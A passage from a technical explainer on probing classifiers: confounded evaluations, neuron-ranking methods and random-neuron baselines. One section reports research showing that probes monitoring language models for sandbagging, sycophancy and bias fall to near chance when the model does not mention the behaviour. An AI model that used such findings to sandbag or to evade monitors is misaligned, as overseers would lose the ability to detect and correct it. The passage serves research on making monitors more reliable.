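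In an ordinary test, the training and test texts came from the same nine corpora. In a stricter one, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan left out one corpus, trained on the other eight and tested on the missing one. Their measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the labels and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalises large errors more than small ones:

| | Same corpora | New corpus |
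|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Classifier given only text, sentence and word length | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Difference | 0.141 | 0.043 |

The probes' average score fell by about 35% (the paper's figure of 37.9% doesn't match its own scores), and their lead over the simple classifier shrank by more than two-thirds. The drop affected both linear and MLP probes. On Qwen3-4B, the best layer's score fell from 0.703 to 0.497 for logistic regression and from 0.734 to 0.468 for an MLP.

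Only 2 of the 806 Italian texts were labelled above the lower intermediate level (B1), compared with 373 of the 488 texts in one English corpus. A text's language was therefore a strong clue to its level, and a probe could have used it. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan attribute the failure to clues of this kind, including topic and type of task.

However, the new corpus was often in a different language, and the corpora assigned levels in different ways. In one, raters compared essays in pairs, while in another the label came from the course a student was taking. Even a probe that measured proficiency well could have disagreed with labels from a different scale. The results still show that an ordinary test greatly overstated how well these probes would work on other corpora.

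### Removing the clue, or reversing it

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a suspected clue in the text by deleting the clue. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) applies this test to probes that monitor language models for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. The text often contains evidence of the behaviour, such as an instruction in the system prompt or a mention in the reasoning. Filtering out this evidence lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

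The paper also reports results for models trained to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is practically chance, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests. The missing text may not explain the whole gap, because models trained to behave in some way may differ from models prompted to do so. A monitor may also legitimately use text that mentions the behaviour, but anyone can read that text without a probe, and the harder cases are those where the model doesn't mention the behaviour.

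*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. If the removal had only left the probes guessing, AUROC should have fallen to about 0.5. Instead, they scored a harmless request above a malicious one more than 90% of the time, so some of the remaining clues must have shifted their scores in the wrong direction.

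Reversing a correlation is a more revealing test than removing it. On a dataset where the labels for the two properties always disagree (κ = 0), the AUROC of a probe that reads only the correlated property should fall towards 0, while that of a probe that reads the intended property should stay near 1. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using linear probes from earlier research that were meant to detect whether a model's statement is true or a lie.

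One of their tests paired true answers that disobeyed an instruction with false answers that obeyed it. For example, a prompt might ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rate the false answers as more truthful. The ninth scored 0.956, but its developers had reversed its direction because that worked better in their experiments. It scored 0.000 on another test, in which the truth conflicted with the beliefs of a character the model was playing.

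von Klinski and colleagues suggest that obedience and truth become linked because developers train models to be honest, so that a lie also breaks a rule. To separate the two, they trained a new linear probe on simple true and false statements together with questions where the prompt demanded a wrong answer. It scored 1.000 on the obedience test. That is unsurprising, since they had designed its training data with such tests in mind.

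In a more informative test, the model played characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, every true answer followed an ordinary prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When von Klinski and colleagues put both true and false answers after the character's prompt, the score of one earlier probe, which reads the model's activations as it answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328. The new probe scored 0.976. An earlier type of truth probe, trained on similar data but without the questions that demanded wrong answers, scored 0.885.

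However, the true answers in this test also go against the prompt, so the test partly measures the same weakness as the obedience test. There are probably other correlations too. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three tests with reversed correlations, including obedience, but scored only 0.171 on the characters' answers.

### How well can a probe do without the property?

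In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) deliberately trained probes on the wrong thing to see how good they would look. They used images and ResNet-50, so their numbers don't carry over directly to language models. For each of 148 objects, such as a horse, they first trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second probe using only images without horses, teaching it to tell 50 images that the first probe had misclassified as horses apart from ordinary ones.

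When tested on real horses and the other objects, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the misaligned ones 74%, where chance is 50%. The weights of the two probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For comparison, the probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44.

The 74% shows that a probe can reach high accuracy without a single example of the object. The similarity is less informative, because Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues chose the second probe's training images using the first probe. Those images already scored high in the first probe's direction, so some similarity was bound to result. Images mistaken for horses may also contain features that help make a horse recognisable, such as four legs, and it isn't obvious that a probe should ignore these.

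A simpler check for text is to train a classifier on surface features alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses this check for probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. If the dataset combines easy questions about events before the model's training cutoff with questions about later events, "correct" and "early" are nearly the same label. A probe could then succeed by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore adds obscure questions about earlier events, which the model often gets wrong, and tests the probe on the earlier questions alone.

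Its baseline classifier receives only features of the prompt, such as the year, subject area, length and keywords. The probe counts as evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it beats this baseline. *Excess Separability* also requires two controls when the label marks a difference between two sets of texts. One uses random labels, and the other is the best classifier researchers can build from the surface differences between the sets. The second control can detect a correlation that the first misses, but only if researchers include the relevant feature.

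### Predicting the activations instead

An ordinary probe predicts one property from the activations, and nothing forces it to choose between properties that go together. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from several properties at once, using ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They measure how much of the variation in the activations remains unexplained on test data. Then they leave out one group of properties, fit the regression again and see how much worse it gets:

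contribution of grammar = unexplained variance without grammar − unexplained variance with all properties

An encoding probe uses regression to predict activations from features such as words and grammatical labels. If leaving out the grammatical labels makes the predictions worse, the activations contain something related to grammar that the word features didn't supply. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probes also receive the word, but each predicts a single property, whereas an encoding probe compares several on the same scale.

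For BERT, Shen and colleagues represented words with static fastText vectors, and grammar with features that included part of speech, dependency type and tree depth. Leaving out either group increased the unexplained variance, and leaving out the words increased it more. The same was true of wav2vec2, a speech model. Shen and colleagues conclude that these models encode syntax beyond what the words alone can explain.

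The speech models also show that this measure can differ greatly from ordinary probe accuracy. After Shen and colleagues trained wav2vec2 to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could still recognise speech sounds from the model's top layers with better than baseline accuracy. But the sounds accounted for very little of the variation in the activations. Leaving them out of the encoding probe hardly made its predictions worse, while leaving out the speaker's identity left almost all of the variation unexplained.

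The method can't divide up what two properties share. Suppose, with invented figures, that the unexplained variance is as follows:

| Properties in the regression | Unexplained variance | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and words | 0.40 | |
| Words only | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Grammar only | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Only grammar can contribute 0.03, only words can contribute 0.12, and either can contribute the other 0.15. If two properties always occurred together, leaving out either one would change nothing, so both would seem unimportant even if the activations depended heavily on what they shared.

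The result also depends on which features the researcher includes and how. In the BERT experiment, the grammatical features included the word's position and the number of words in the sentence. BERT receives each token's position as part of its input, so some of the contribution credited to grammar may come from position. Parts of speech may also help because a linear regression can't extract everything about a word from its fastText vector. Both possibilities weaken the conclusion about syntax, though neither shows it is wrong. Shen and colleagues warn that a group's measured contribution depends on how many features it has and how detailed they are, and that the method finds statistical associations, not causes.

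## How is a probe used to rank neurons?

Once researchers know that a representation encodes a property, they often want to know which neurons encode it. They rank the neurons by importance, so that the top ten, for example, are the ten that together give the most information about the property. A ranking can indicate whether the property is encoded in a few neurons or spread across hundreds. It can also suggest which neurons to change to control a model's output, or which to leave out of a smaller model.

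Antverg and Belinkov define the ideal ranking as one whose first k neurons are the best set of k neurons for every k. Such a ranking may not exist. Suppose a property depends on the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and neuron 3 is a slightly noisy copy of that sum. Neuron 3 is the best single neuron, but neurons 1 and 2 are the best pair, so no ranking is right for both sizes.

Even for a single set size, there are usually too many sets to check. A BERT layer has 294,528 pairs of neurons and about 2 × 10²² sets of ten. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

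A greedy search takes less computation. It finds the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to it, and so on. But as Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, an ordinary probe must be retrained for every candidate. Choosing the top 50 of 768 neurons this way means training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes for a single property. (A complete ranking would take 295,296 probes, not the 768! given by Antverg and Belinkov, which is the number of possible rankings.) Researchers therefore use shortcuts.

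### Ranking by weights

The most common shortcut is to sort the neurons by their absolute weights in a linear probe, as Dalvi and colleagues did. They trained the probe on all the neurons at once by minimising

−Σ log P(correct label | vector) + λ₁ Σ|w| + λ₂ Σw²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second, the L1 or lasso penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push most weights to exactly zero. The third, the L2 or ridge penalty, adds up the squared weights. It shrinks weights, usually without making them zero, and tends to spread weight across correlated neurons. Using both penalties is called elastic net.

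With many labels, each neuron has a weight for each label. Dalvi and colleagues first took the highest-weighted neurons that together made up a small share of each label's total absolute weight, then gradually raised that share to add more neurons to the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov found that this gave each label the same number of places in the ranking, even if one label depended on ten neurons and another on two. They instead ranked neurons by their average absolute weight across all labels.

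The L1 and L2 penalties suit different assumptions about how the model stores a property. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) associates L1 with a few specialised neurons and L2 with groups of neurons that carry the property jointly.

The best-known example of a specialised neuron comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained L1-penalised probes on the 4,096 neurons of a recurrent network and found one neuron that tracked sentiment. A threshold on that neuron alone classified 92.30% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096. They chose the L1 penalty because it was more accurate with few labelled examples, not to find specialised neurons.

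Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, 2019) used a linear probe with L2 regularisation to predict how deeply nested each word was in its sentence. They called neurons with unusually large weights "syntax units". But they warned that correlations between neurons could affect what the weights mean, so they also tested the effect of switching these neurons off.

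Dalvi and colleagues chose elastic net to allow for both cases, and set λ₁ and λ₂ to 0.00001 each. On English parts of speech, this gave 93.40% accuracy, compared with 94.01% without penalties. But accuracy gives little basis for choosing λ₂, which affects how correlated neurons share weight. With λ₁ fixed, accuracy stayed between 93.37% and 93.41% as λ₂ increased from zero to 0.0001.

Some neurons near the top of these rankings are easy to interpret. The ten words that most activated one neuron in a translation model were nine names of months and "presidential". Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many top-ranked neurons made up 25% of the weight for each label, and found a couple for months but several dozen for nouns. Comparing labels this way is informative, but the counts depend on the penalty, since a stronger L1 penalty concentrates the weight in fewer neurons.

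### Same predictions, different rankings

Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can give weight to a neuron that doesn't carry the property. Weights can also mislead when every neuron does carry it. Suppose a property has two equally common values, such as singular and plural, and consider three neurons:

- A's average is 2 higher for plural words than for singular ones.
- B is an exact copy of A.
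- C's average is 1.5 higher for plural words, and C is independent of A among words of the same number.

Among words of the same number, each neuron follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible probe then computes 2A + 1.5C plus a constant. Because A and B are always equal, it can put the whole weight of 2 on A or share it with B, and every prediction stays the same:

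| | Weights (A, B, C) | Ranking | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squares (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | (2, 0, 1.5) | A, C, B | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| Shared | (1, 1, 1.5) | C, then A and B | 3.5 | 4.25 |

L2 spreads the weight across both neurons, and so does elastic net, because the L2 part of its penalty is smaller when the weight is shared. When the neurons are exact copies, the L1 penalty is the same whichever one gets the weight. If they are only close copies, which is more usual, L1 tends to keep whichever is slightly more useful in the training data and drop the other. A different sample of text could reverse that choice. Without any penalty, even the weights (100, −98, 1.5) would be equally good.

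Putting all the weight on A produces a compact set of neurons, but B's weight of zero wrongly suggests that B carries no information about the property. Sharing the weight treats A and B alike, but ranks C first even though C is the worst single predictor. A probe on C alone would be right 77.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a probe on A alone. The problem grows with the number of copies. If ten identical neurons shared the weight of 2, each would get 0.2, and the neurons with the most useful information would be at the bottom of the ranking.

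### The scale of a neuron

Weights also depend on how large a neuron's values are. If C's values were ten times larger, a weight of 0.15 would have the same effect as 1.5. With the weights shared, C would fall from first to last in the ranking, even though the probe's predictions would stay the same. Penalties worsen this problem because they favour neurons with large values, which need only small weights.

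The usual remedy is to normalise each neuron before training the probe:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation

If the neurons' activations are standardised first, each weight measures how much the probe's score changes when that neuron's activation changes by one standard deviation, regardless of its original units.

Normalisation can change the results considerably. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) ranked neurons for parts of speech across all the layers of two language models, BERT and XLNet, with and without normalisation. Normalisation moved BERT's last layer from contributing the fewest top neurons to being among the largest contributors. XLNet's embedding layer went from contributing none to contributing the most. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained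 Language Models*, had used the same kind of ranking to conclude that XLNet stores properties in more localised groups of neurons than BERT does. Comparisons like this one may also depend on normalisation.

Normalising removes differences in variance, though, and a neuron's variance may itself be a sign that the neuron matters to the model. It also can't fix the problem of duplicates, because A and B are still identical after normalisation.

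### Greedy selection with a Gaussian classifier

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues suspected that ranking by performance would be more robust than ranking by weights. To make a greedy search affordable, they used a classifier that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as past tense, it models the vectors h of words with that value as a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution:

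P(v | h) = P(v) N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ) / Σᵤ P(u) N(h; μᵤ, Σᵤ)

For words with value v, μᵥ contains each neuron's average, and Σᵥ contains the neurons' variances and covariances. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible values u. A classifier for ten neurons needs only those ten entries of μᵥ and the matching 10 × 10 part of Σᵥ, so the search can try every remaining neuron at each step and keep the one that gives the correct values the highest log-probability on held-out text.

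Torroba Hennigen and colleagues applied this method to multilingual BERT's last layer in 36 languages. On average, about 35 of the 768 neurons were enough to capture most of the information the classifier could extract about a grammatical property. For fastText's static word vectors, about ten were enough.

The Gaussian classifier can detect differences that a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum, misses. For example, a neuron might have the same average value for singular and plural words but vary more among plural ones.

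The Gaussian classifier relies on neuron activations being roughly normally distributed. Adding a neuron can't reduce the true amount of information about a property, yet the estimates fell after a certain number had been added. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports the same drop and cites it as confirmation that some neurons don't fit the Gaussian assumption. An informative neuron may therefore rank low because the classifier models it badly. The greedy search also never revisits a choice, so it can miss two neurons that are useful only as a pair.

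### Probeless

Antverg and Belinkov's own method, Probeless, doesn't train a classifier at all. It averages the vectors of all the words with each value of the property, and scores each neuron by how far apart its averages are:

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is the average vector for value z and the sum runs over pairs of values. If a neuron averages 0.1 for first-person verbs, 0.5 for second-person ones and 0.9 for third-person ones, its score is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6. The neuron with the highest score comes first.

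Probeless treats a neuron as important if its averages for different values of a property are far apart, regardless of how much the neuron varies around those averages. For example, if a property has two equally common values, a normally distributed neuron whose averages differ by 1 and whose standard deviation is 5 predicts the value correctly only 54% of the time. Another whose averages differ by 0.5 and whose standard deviation is 0.1 is right 99% of the time, but Probeless ranks it lower.

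Scale also affects Probeless rankings, but in the opposite direction to rankings by probe weight. Multiplying a neuron's values by ten multiplies its Probeless score by ten, while a linear probe would need only a tenth of the weight on that neuron to make the same predictions.

Probeless also scores each neuron separately. This makes it stable, because identical neurons get identical scores, but it can fill the top of the ranking with duplicates. Sajjad and colleagues note in their survey of neuron-level methods that methods which score neurons separately don't account for groups of neurons that work together.

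The example with neurons A, B and C shows how the methods differ. The last two columns give the accuracy of the best possible probe on the top-ranked neurons:

| Method | Ranking | Top neuron (%) | Top two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all weight on A | A, C, B | 84.1 | 89.4 |
| Linear, weight shared | C, then A and B | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Gaussian, greedy | A or B, then C, then the copy | 84.1 | 89.4 |
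| Probeless | A and B, then C | 84.1 | 84.1 |

The greedy search does well here because the example satisfies its assumptions. Antverg and Belinkov found that, on real models, which ranking appears best also depends on the probe used to test the rankings.

The methods often choose different neurons in real models, though they agree more than they would by chance. Fan and colleagues measured the overlap between two methods as the number of neurons both selected, divided by the number at least one selected. For parts of speech in BERT, Probeless had an average overlap of 0.27 with the other methods, elastic net 0.26 and the Gaussian method 0.09, compared with 0.02 for random selections.

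The Gaussian ranking also varied most between languages. Under Probeless, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for singular and plural, compared with 13 expected by chance. The Gaussian rankings rarely agreed across languages, which Antverg and Belinkov suggest may be a weakness. The disagreement may arise because a greedy search picks one neuron from a group of near-duplicates, and may pick a different one in each language.

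### Do "hallucination neurons" form a unique set?

Gao and colleagues (2025) used a sparse probe, which gives weight to only a few neurons. They reported that a small set of "H-neurons" predicts when a language model will hallucinate, that is, produce false or unsupported statements. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a probe picks out a unique set of neurons.

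One study tested two related models, Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, on 2,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions from the web). Each model answered every question ten times, and the study kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. The study then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to tell the two groups apart.

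The probe's inputs measured how much each neuron in the models' feedforward blocks contributed to its layer's output. Each block has 10,240 neurons, so 34 layers gave 348,160 in total. The probes gave non-zero weights to between two and nine of them. On Gemma, the AUROC was 0.974 for BioASQ, 0.811 for TriviaQA and 0.628 for NQ-Open, so a few neurons could predict hallucination well on at least two of the datasets.

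Cavus and colleagues then ran three checks on Gemma's selected neurons, using a repeat run for TriviaQA that selected ten:

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resamples | Also in the L2 probe's top neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

For the resamples, they drew five random versions of the training data and repeated the selection on each. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten typically share six or seven neurons. For the last column, they trained a probe with an L2 penalty and took the same number of neurons from the top of its ranking. Only 3 of the 22 neurons chosen with L1 were also chosen with L2.

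They conclude that the selected neurons predict hallucination but aren't the only set that could, because L1 keeps only some of the neurons in each correlated group. The disagreement between L1 and L2 fits this explanation. The correlations alone are weaker evidence, since two neurons with a correlation of 0.7 share only about half their variance and may not be interchangeable. Some instability between resamples is also normal, because each leaves out about a third of the original examples.

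Comparing datasets supports the same conclusion. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four selected neurons, far more than expected by chance, but BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The probe trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so information about hallucination must be available from more than one set of neurons.

Cavus and colleagues also claim that the selected neurons influence the model's answers more than random ones do, but the evidence is weak. Suppressing the selected neurons on TriviaQA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The significance test compared suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random ones.

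## Why does a probe's accuracy not show how good its neuron ranking is?

Ranking methods often choose different neurons, so researchers need a way to tell which ranking is best. They usually train a probe on only the top k neurons of a ranking and measure its accuracy on held-out text. Dalvi et al. and Torroba Hennigen et al. both tested their rankings this way, each using the same kind of probe that had produced the ranking.

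Antverg and Belinkov object that the probe's accuracy depends both on which neurons it receives (ranking quality) and on how well it predicts the property from whatever neurons it receives (classification quality). A good probe can therefore make a poor ranking look good.

### Splitting the difference

Suppose a Gaussian probe and a linear probe each try both rankings, using the top ten neurons. The accuracies are invented:

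| | Gaussian ranking | Linear ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian probe | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.74 |

The usual comparison uses only two of these numbers: 0.90 for the Gaussian probe with its own ranking, and 0.74 for the linear probe with its own. The Gaussian ranking seems to be better by 0.16. But when both probes use the Gaussian ranking, the Gaussian probe is already 0.12 ahead. Switching the linear probe from its own ranking to the Gaussian one gains only 0.04:

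0.90 − 0.74 = (0.90 − 0.78) + (0.78 − 0.74) = 0.12 + 0.04

Three-quarters of the Gaussian method's apparent advantage comes from its probe. Its ranking could even be the worse of the two. If the Gaussian probe scored 0.93 with the linear ranking, and the linear probe scored 0.71 with the Gaussian ranking, the linear ranking would be better with both probes. The usual comparison, which tests each probe only with its own ranking, would still give 0.90 for the Gaussian method and 0.74 for the linear one.

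### Two probes and seven rankings

Antverg and Belinkov made a larger version of this table for two multilingual models, M-BERT (multilingual BERT) and XLM-R. They used nine languages, including Arabic, Finnish and Hindi, and 13 grammatical attributes, such as tense, gender and part of speech. Not every attribute was available in every language, which left 52 language-attribute pairs. They tested each pair at layers 2, 7 and 12, which gave 156 configurations per model.

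In each configuration, they trained a linear and a Gaussian probe on the top neurons of seven rankings, using up to 150 neurons at a time. Three rankings came from the linear, Gaussian and Probeless methods. Three more reversed those rankings, putting the supposedly least informative neurons first, and the seventh was random.

If accuracy mainly reflected the ranking, any probe with a proper ranking should beat any probe with a random one, and reversed rankings should do worst. Antverg and Belinkov found this in almost half of the configurations, which they call the Standard pattern. The others followed one of two patterns:

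- **G>L:** After a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own ranking.
- **L>G:** The Gaussian probe soon failed, and the linear probe was more accurate with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian probe was with its own.

So in about half of the configurations, the usual comparison could favour a random or deliberately bad ranking. XLM-R gave very similar results, and most configurations followed the same pattern in both models.

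The shares are approximate. Antverg and Belinkov grouped the configurations with K-means clustering, which always returns the number of groups requested, in this case three. They left out the reversed rankings because these added too much noise.

A bad ranking also lowers a probe's accuracy less with 150 neurons than with ten. The 150 neurons are about a fifth of the layer, and even a random fifth may contain much of the information if many neurons carry the property. With all 768, every ranking gives the probe the same input, so any remaining difference in accuracy must come from the probes. This makes the two surprising patterns easier to understand, but it also means that accuracy with many neurons is a poor test of a ranking.

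### Why the Gaussian probe does so well, and so badly

When both probes used the same ranking, the Gaussian probe was usually better. It was significantly more accurate for six of the seven rankings with ten neurons, and for five of the seven with 50 or 150 neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov attribute much of this to memorisation. They ran control tasks that gave word types random labels, and found that the linear probe was more selective in every configuration beyond a certain number of neurons, whichever ranking it used. Most of the part-of-speech configurations also followed the G>L pattern. Many words in those configurations are function words, such as pronouns and determiners, and a probe can do well on these by memorising each word's tag.

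The part-of-speech results are more direct evidence of memorisation on the real task than selectivity is, but part of speech might also suit the Gaussian probe for other reasons.

The Gaussian probe certainly has more room to memorise. For each value of a property, a linear probe on k neurons has k weights and a constant. A Gaussian probe has k averages and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances:

| Neurons | Linear probe: numbers per value | Gaussian probe: numbers per value |
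|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 65 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,325 |
| 150 | 151 | 11,475 |

These counts are only a rough guide. The covariances also let the Gaussian probe form curved boundaries between values, which a linear probe can't do.

In the L>G pattern, the Gaussian probe's accuracy was mediocre and eventually fell as the probe received more neurons, sometimes below that of always guessing the most common value. One example is animacy in Russian (whether a noun refers to a living thing) at layer 2 of XLM-R. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had already found that in such cases few or none of the informative neurons follow the normal distribution that the probe assumes.

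*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* also suggests that the Gaussian probe performs badly on large sets of neurons. The paper introduced a probe that extracted more information than the Gaussian probe in 50% of experiments with ten neurons, 70% with 100 and 99% with 250. The new probe extracted more information than a linear probe in at least 98% of experiments at every set size.

### Which ranking was better?

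To compare rankings fairly, a researcher can test them with the same probe. Antverg and Belinkov found that, with small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, although they had expected each probe to do best with its own ranking. As the sets grew, the linear probe's own ranking eventually became better. The Probeless ranking usually gave lower accuracy than either.

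They suggest that two known weaknesses of the Gaussian method explain this. Its greedy search is more likely to miss the best set of neurons as the sets get larger, and the method tends to leave out informative neurons whose activations aren't normally distributed.

Ranking quality and classification quality are different, but when the probe also produces the ranking, a weakness in the probe can make the ranking worse. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) uses Probeless partly to avoid this problem. That removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

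The usual comparison, in which each probe uses its own ranking, would have led to a similar conclusion about which ranking was better. The Gaussian combination was significantly more accurate with 10 and 50 neurons, and the linear combination with 150. So the usual comparison can put the rankings in the right order, but it can't show how much of the Gaussian method's lead came from its ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that all three methods generally rank informative neurons above uninformative ones, even if none of the rankings is optimal. Each probe was significantly more accurate with any method's ranking than with a random one, and significantly more accurate with a random ranking than with a reversed one. The tests probably overstate the significance, because they treat the 156 configurations as independent although many share a language or an attribute.

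### A ranking can be good for one probe and bad for another

In the invented table of accuracies, the Gaussian ranking was better by 0.04 with either probe. Real differences may not be this consistent, because two probes may be able to use different neurons.

Suppose singular and plural words are equally common, and consider two independent, normally distributed neurons. Neuron X has the same average for both, but a standard deviation of 1 for singular words and 3 for plural ones. Neuron Y has a standard deviation of 1 for both, and an average that is 1 higher for plural words. A Gaussian ranking puts X first because it carries slightly more information. A linear ranking puts Y first, since logistic regression would give X a weight of zero. With only the top neuron, the probes would score:

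| | Gaussian ranking (X first) | Linear ranking (Y first) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian probe | 74.2% | 69.1% |
| Linear probe | 50.0% | 69.1% |

The Gaussian ranking is 5.1 points better with the Gaussian probe and 19.1 points worse with the linear one. Accuracy only shows how useful the neurons are to a particular probe, so neither figure measures the true quality of the ranking. If two probes give conflicting results like these, a researcher should report both.

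The linear probe had an advantage with its own ranking, because it could use the neurons that ranking placed highest, but it still did better with the Gaussian ranking. This makes it more convincing that the Gaussian ranking is better for small sets of neurons. It is also a reason to judge rankings without any probe, as Fan and colleagues do by measuring agreement between methods.

### Which comparisons are still valid?

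The criticism applies when the probe changes along with the ranking. If a researcher tests two rankings with the same kind of probe and the same number of neurons, any difference in accuracy must come from the neurons or from chance. Comparing a ranking with randomly chosen neurons is valid for the same reason.

If a probe can predict tense from ten neurons with 90% accuracy on new words, those neurons contain information about tense, however they were chosen. But this accuracy doesn't show that ten other neurons would do worse.

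Many recent studies therefore include random neurons as a baseline. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) plots the performance of neurons chosen with an L1 penalty against that of random ones. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the sparse probe that had selected their hallucination neurons with linear classifiers trained on the same number of random neurons. On TriviaQA, the sparse probe was 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate in all six models. Across four datasets, it was more accurate in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about things that don't exist, where the sparse probe scored 43.1% and the random-neuron classifiers scored 50.6%.

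Both sets of neurons were used as inputs to linear classifiers, so this is good evidence that the selection beats chance. It doesn't show that the selection is better than another method's, because the paper's detection results include no rival ranking.

Gaps like these are comparable only if they use the same baseline. Cavus and colleagues write that their replication exceeds the original gaps on TriviaQA and BioASQ. For TriviaQA on Gemma 3 4B, they report a gap of 0.311, against 0.149 in the original. Their gap is the probe's AUROC of 0.811 minus the 0.5 expected from chance, while the original gap is the chosen neurons' accuracy of 76.9% minus the random neurons' 62.0%. Subtracting chance counts everything the probe can learn as a benefit of the selection, including what it could have learned from random neurons. The two gaps therefore aren't comparable, and they also use different metrics.

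### When random neurons do just as well

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, show how misleading the results can be without this baseline. They ranked feedforward neurons by a score similar to that of Probeless, based on how far a neuron's average contribution differs between truthful and hallucinated answers. They then trained linear probes on several thousand neurons at a time to predict hallucination. The AUROCs on the dataset they used for ranking, with separate training and test questions, were:

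| Input to the probe | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| The final layer's representation | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

The top-ranked neurons beat the final layer's representation in all three models and were far better than the bottom-ranked ones. But random neurons were slightly better still in every model, so those two comparisons don't show that the ranking succeeded. One likely reason is that this score, like Probeless's, can fill the top of the ranking with near-duplicates. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect such overlap in the later layers, where most of the selected neurons were.

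The near-chance scores of the bottom-ranked neurons may also come partly from the probe. The linear probes had an L2 penalty, and the researchers didn't rescale the inputs. Neurons with small values tend to rank low, and the penalty also makes them harder for the probe to use. Neurons that varied more than most but scored low in the ranking reached AUROCs of 0.568 to 0.600, which is better than the bottom-ranked neurons but still much worse than random ones. The ranking therefore contains some information about which neurons are useful.

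The ranking helped more with small sets of neurons. On TriviaQA, Derogar Odolou and colleagues compared sets of four to 256 top-ranked neurons with random neurons from the same layers. The top-ranked neurons did better in all three models at every size, and the difference was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they did better only in sets of up to 64 neurons in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen.

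Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar limit in four models answering medical questions. They ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each one alone predicted hallucination, then trained the same kind of linear probe on sets of top-ranked neurons and on random sets. Using the ranking improved the probe mainly when it had fewer than about 50 neurons, and made no difference by about 300. In BioMistral 7B, the probe's AUROC was 0.808 with selected neurons and 0.807 with 500 random ones.

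A probe on all 14,336 neurons in the same BioMistral layer scored only 0.769. Since the full layer contains every neuron in the smaller sets, the lower score must come from the probe, which probably overfits when it has so many inputs. Comparing sets of different sizes therefore mixes the two factors again, even with the same kind of probe.

### Using a second probe isn't enough

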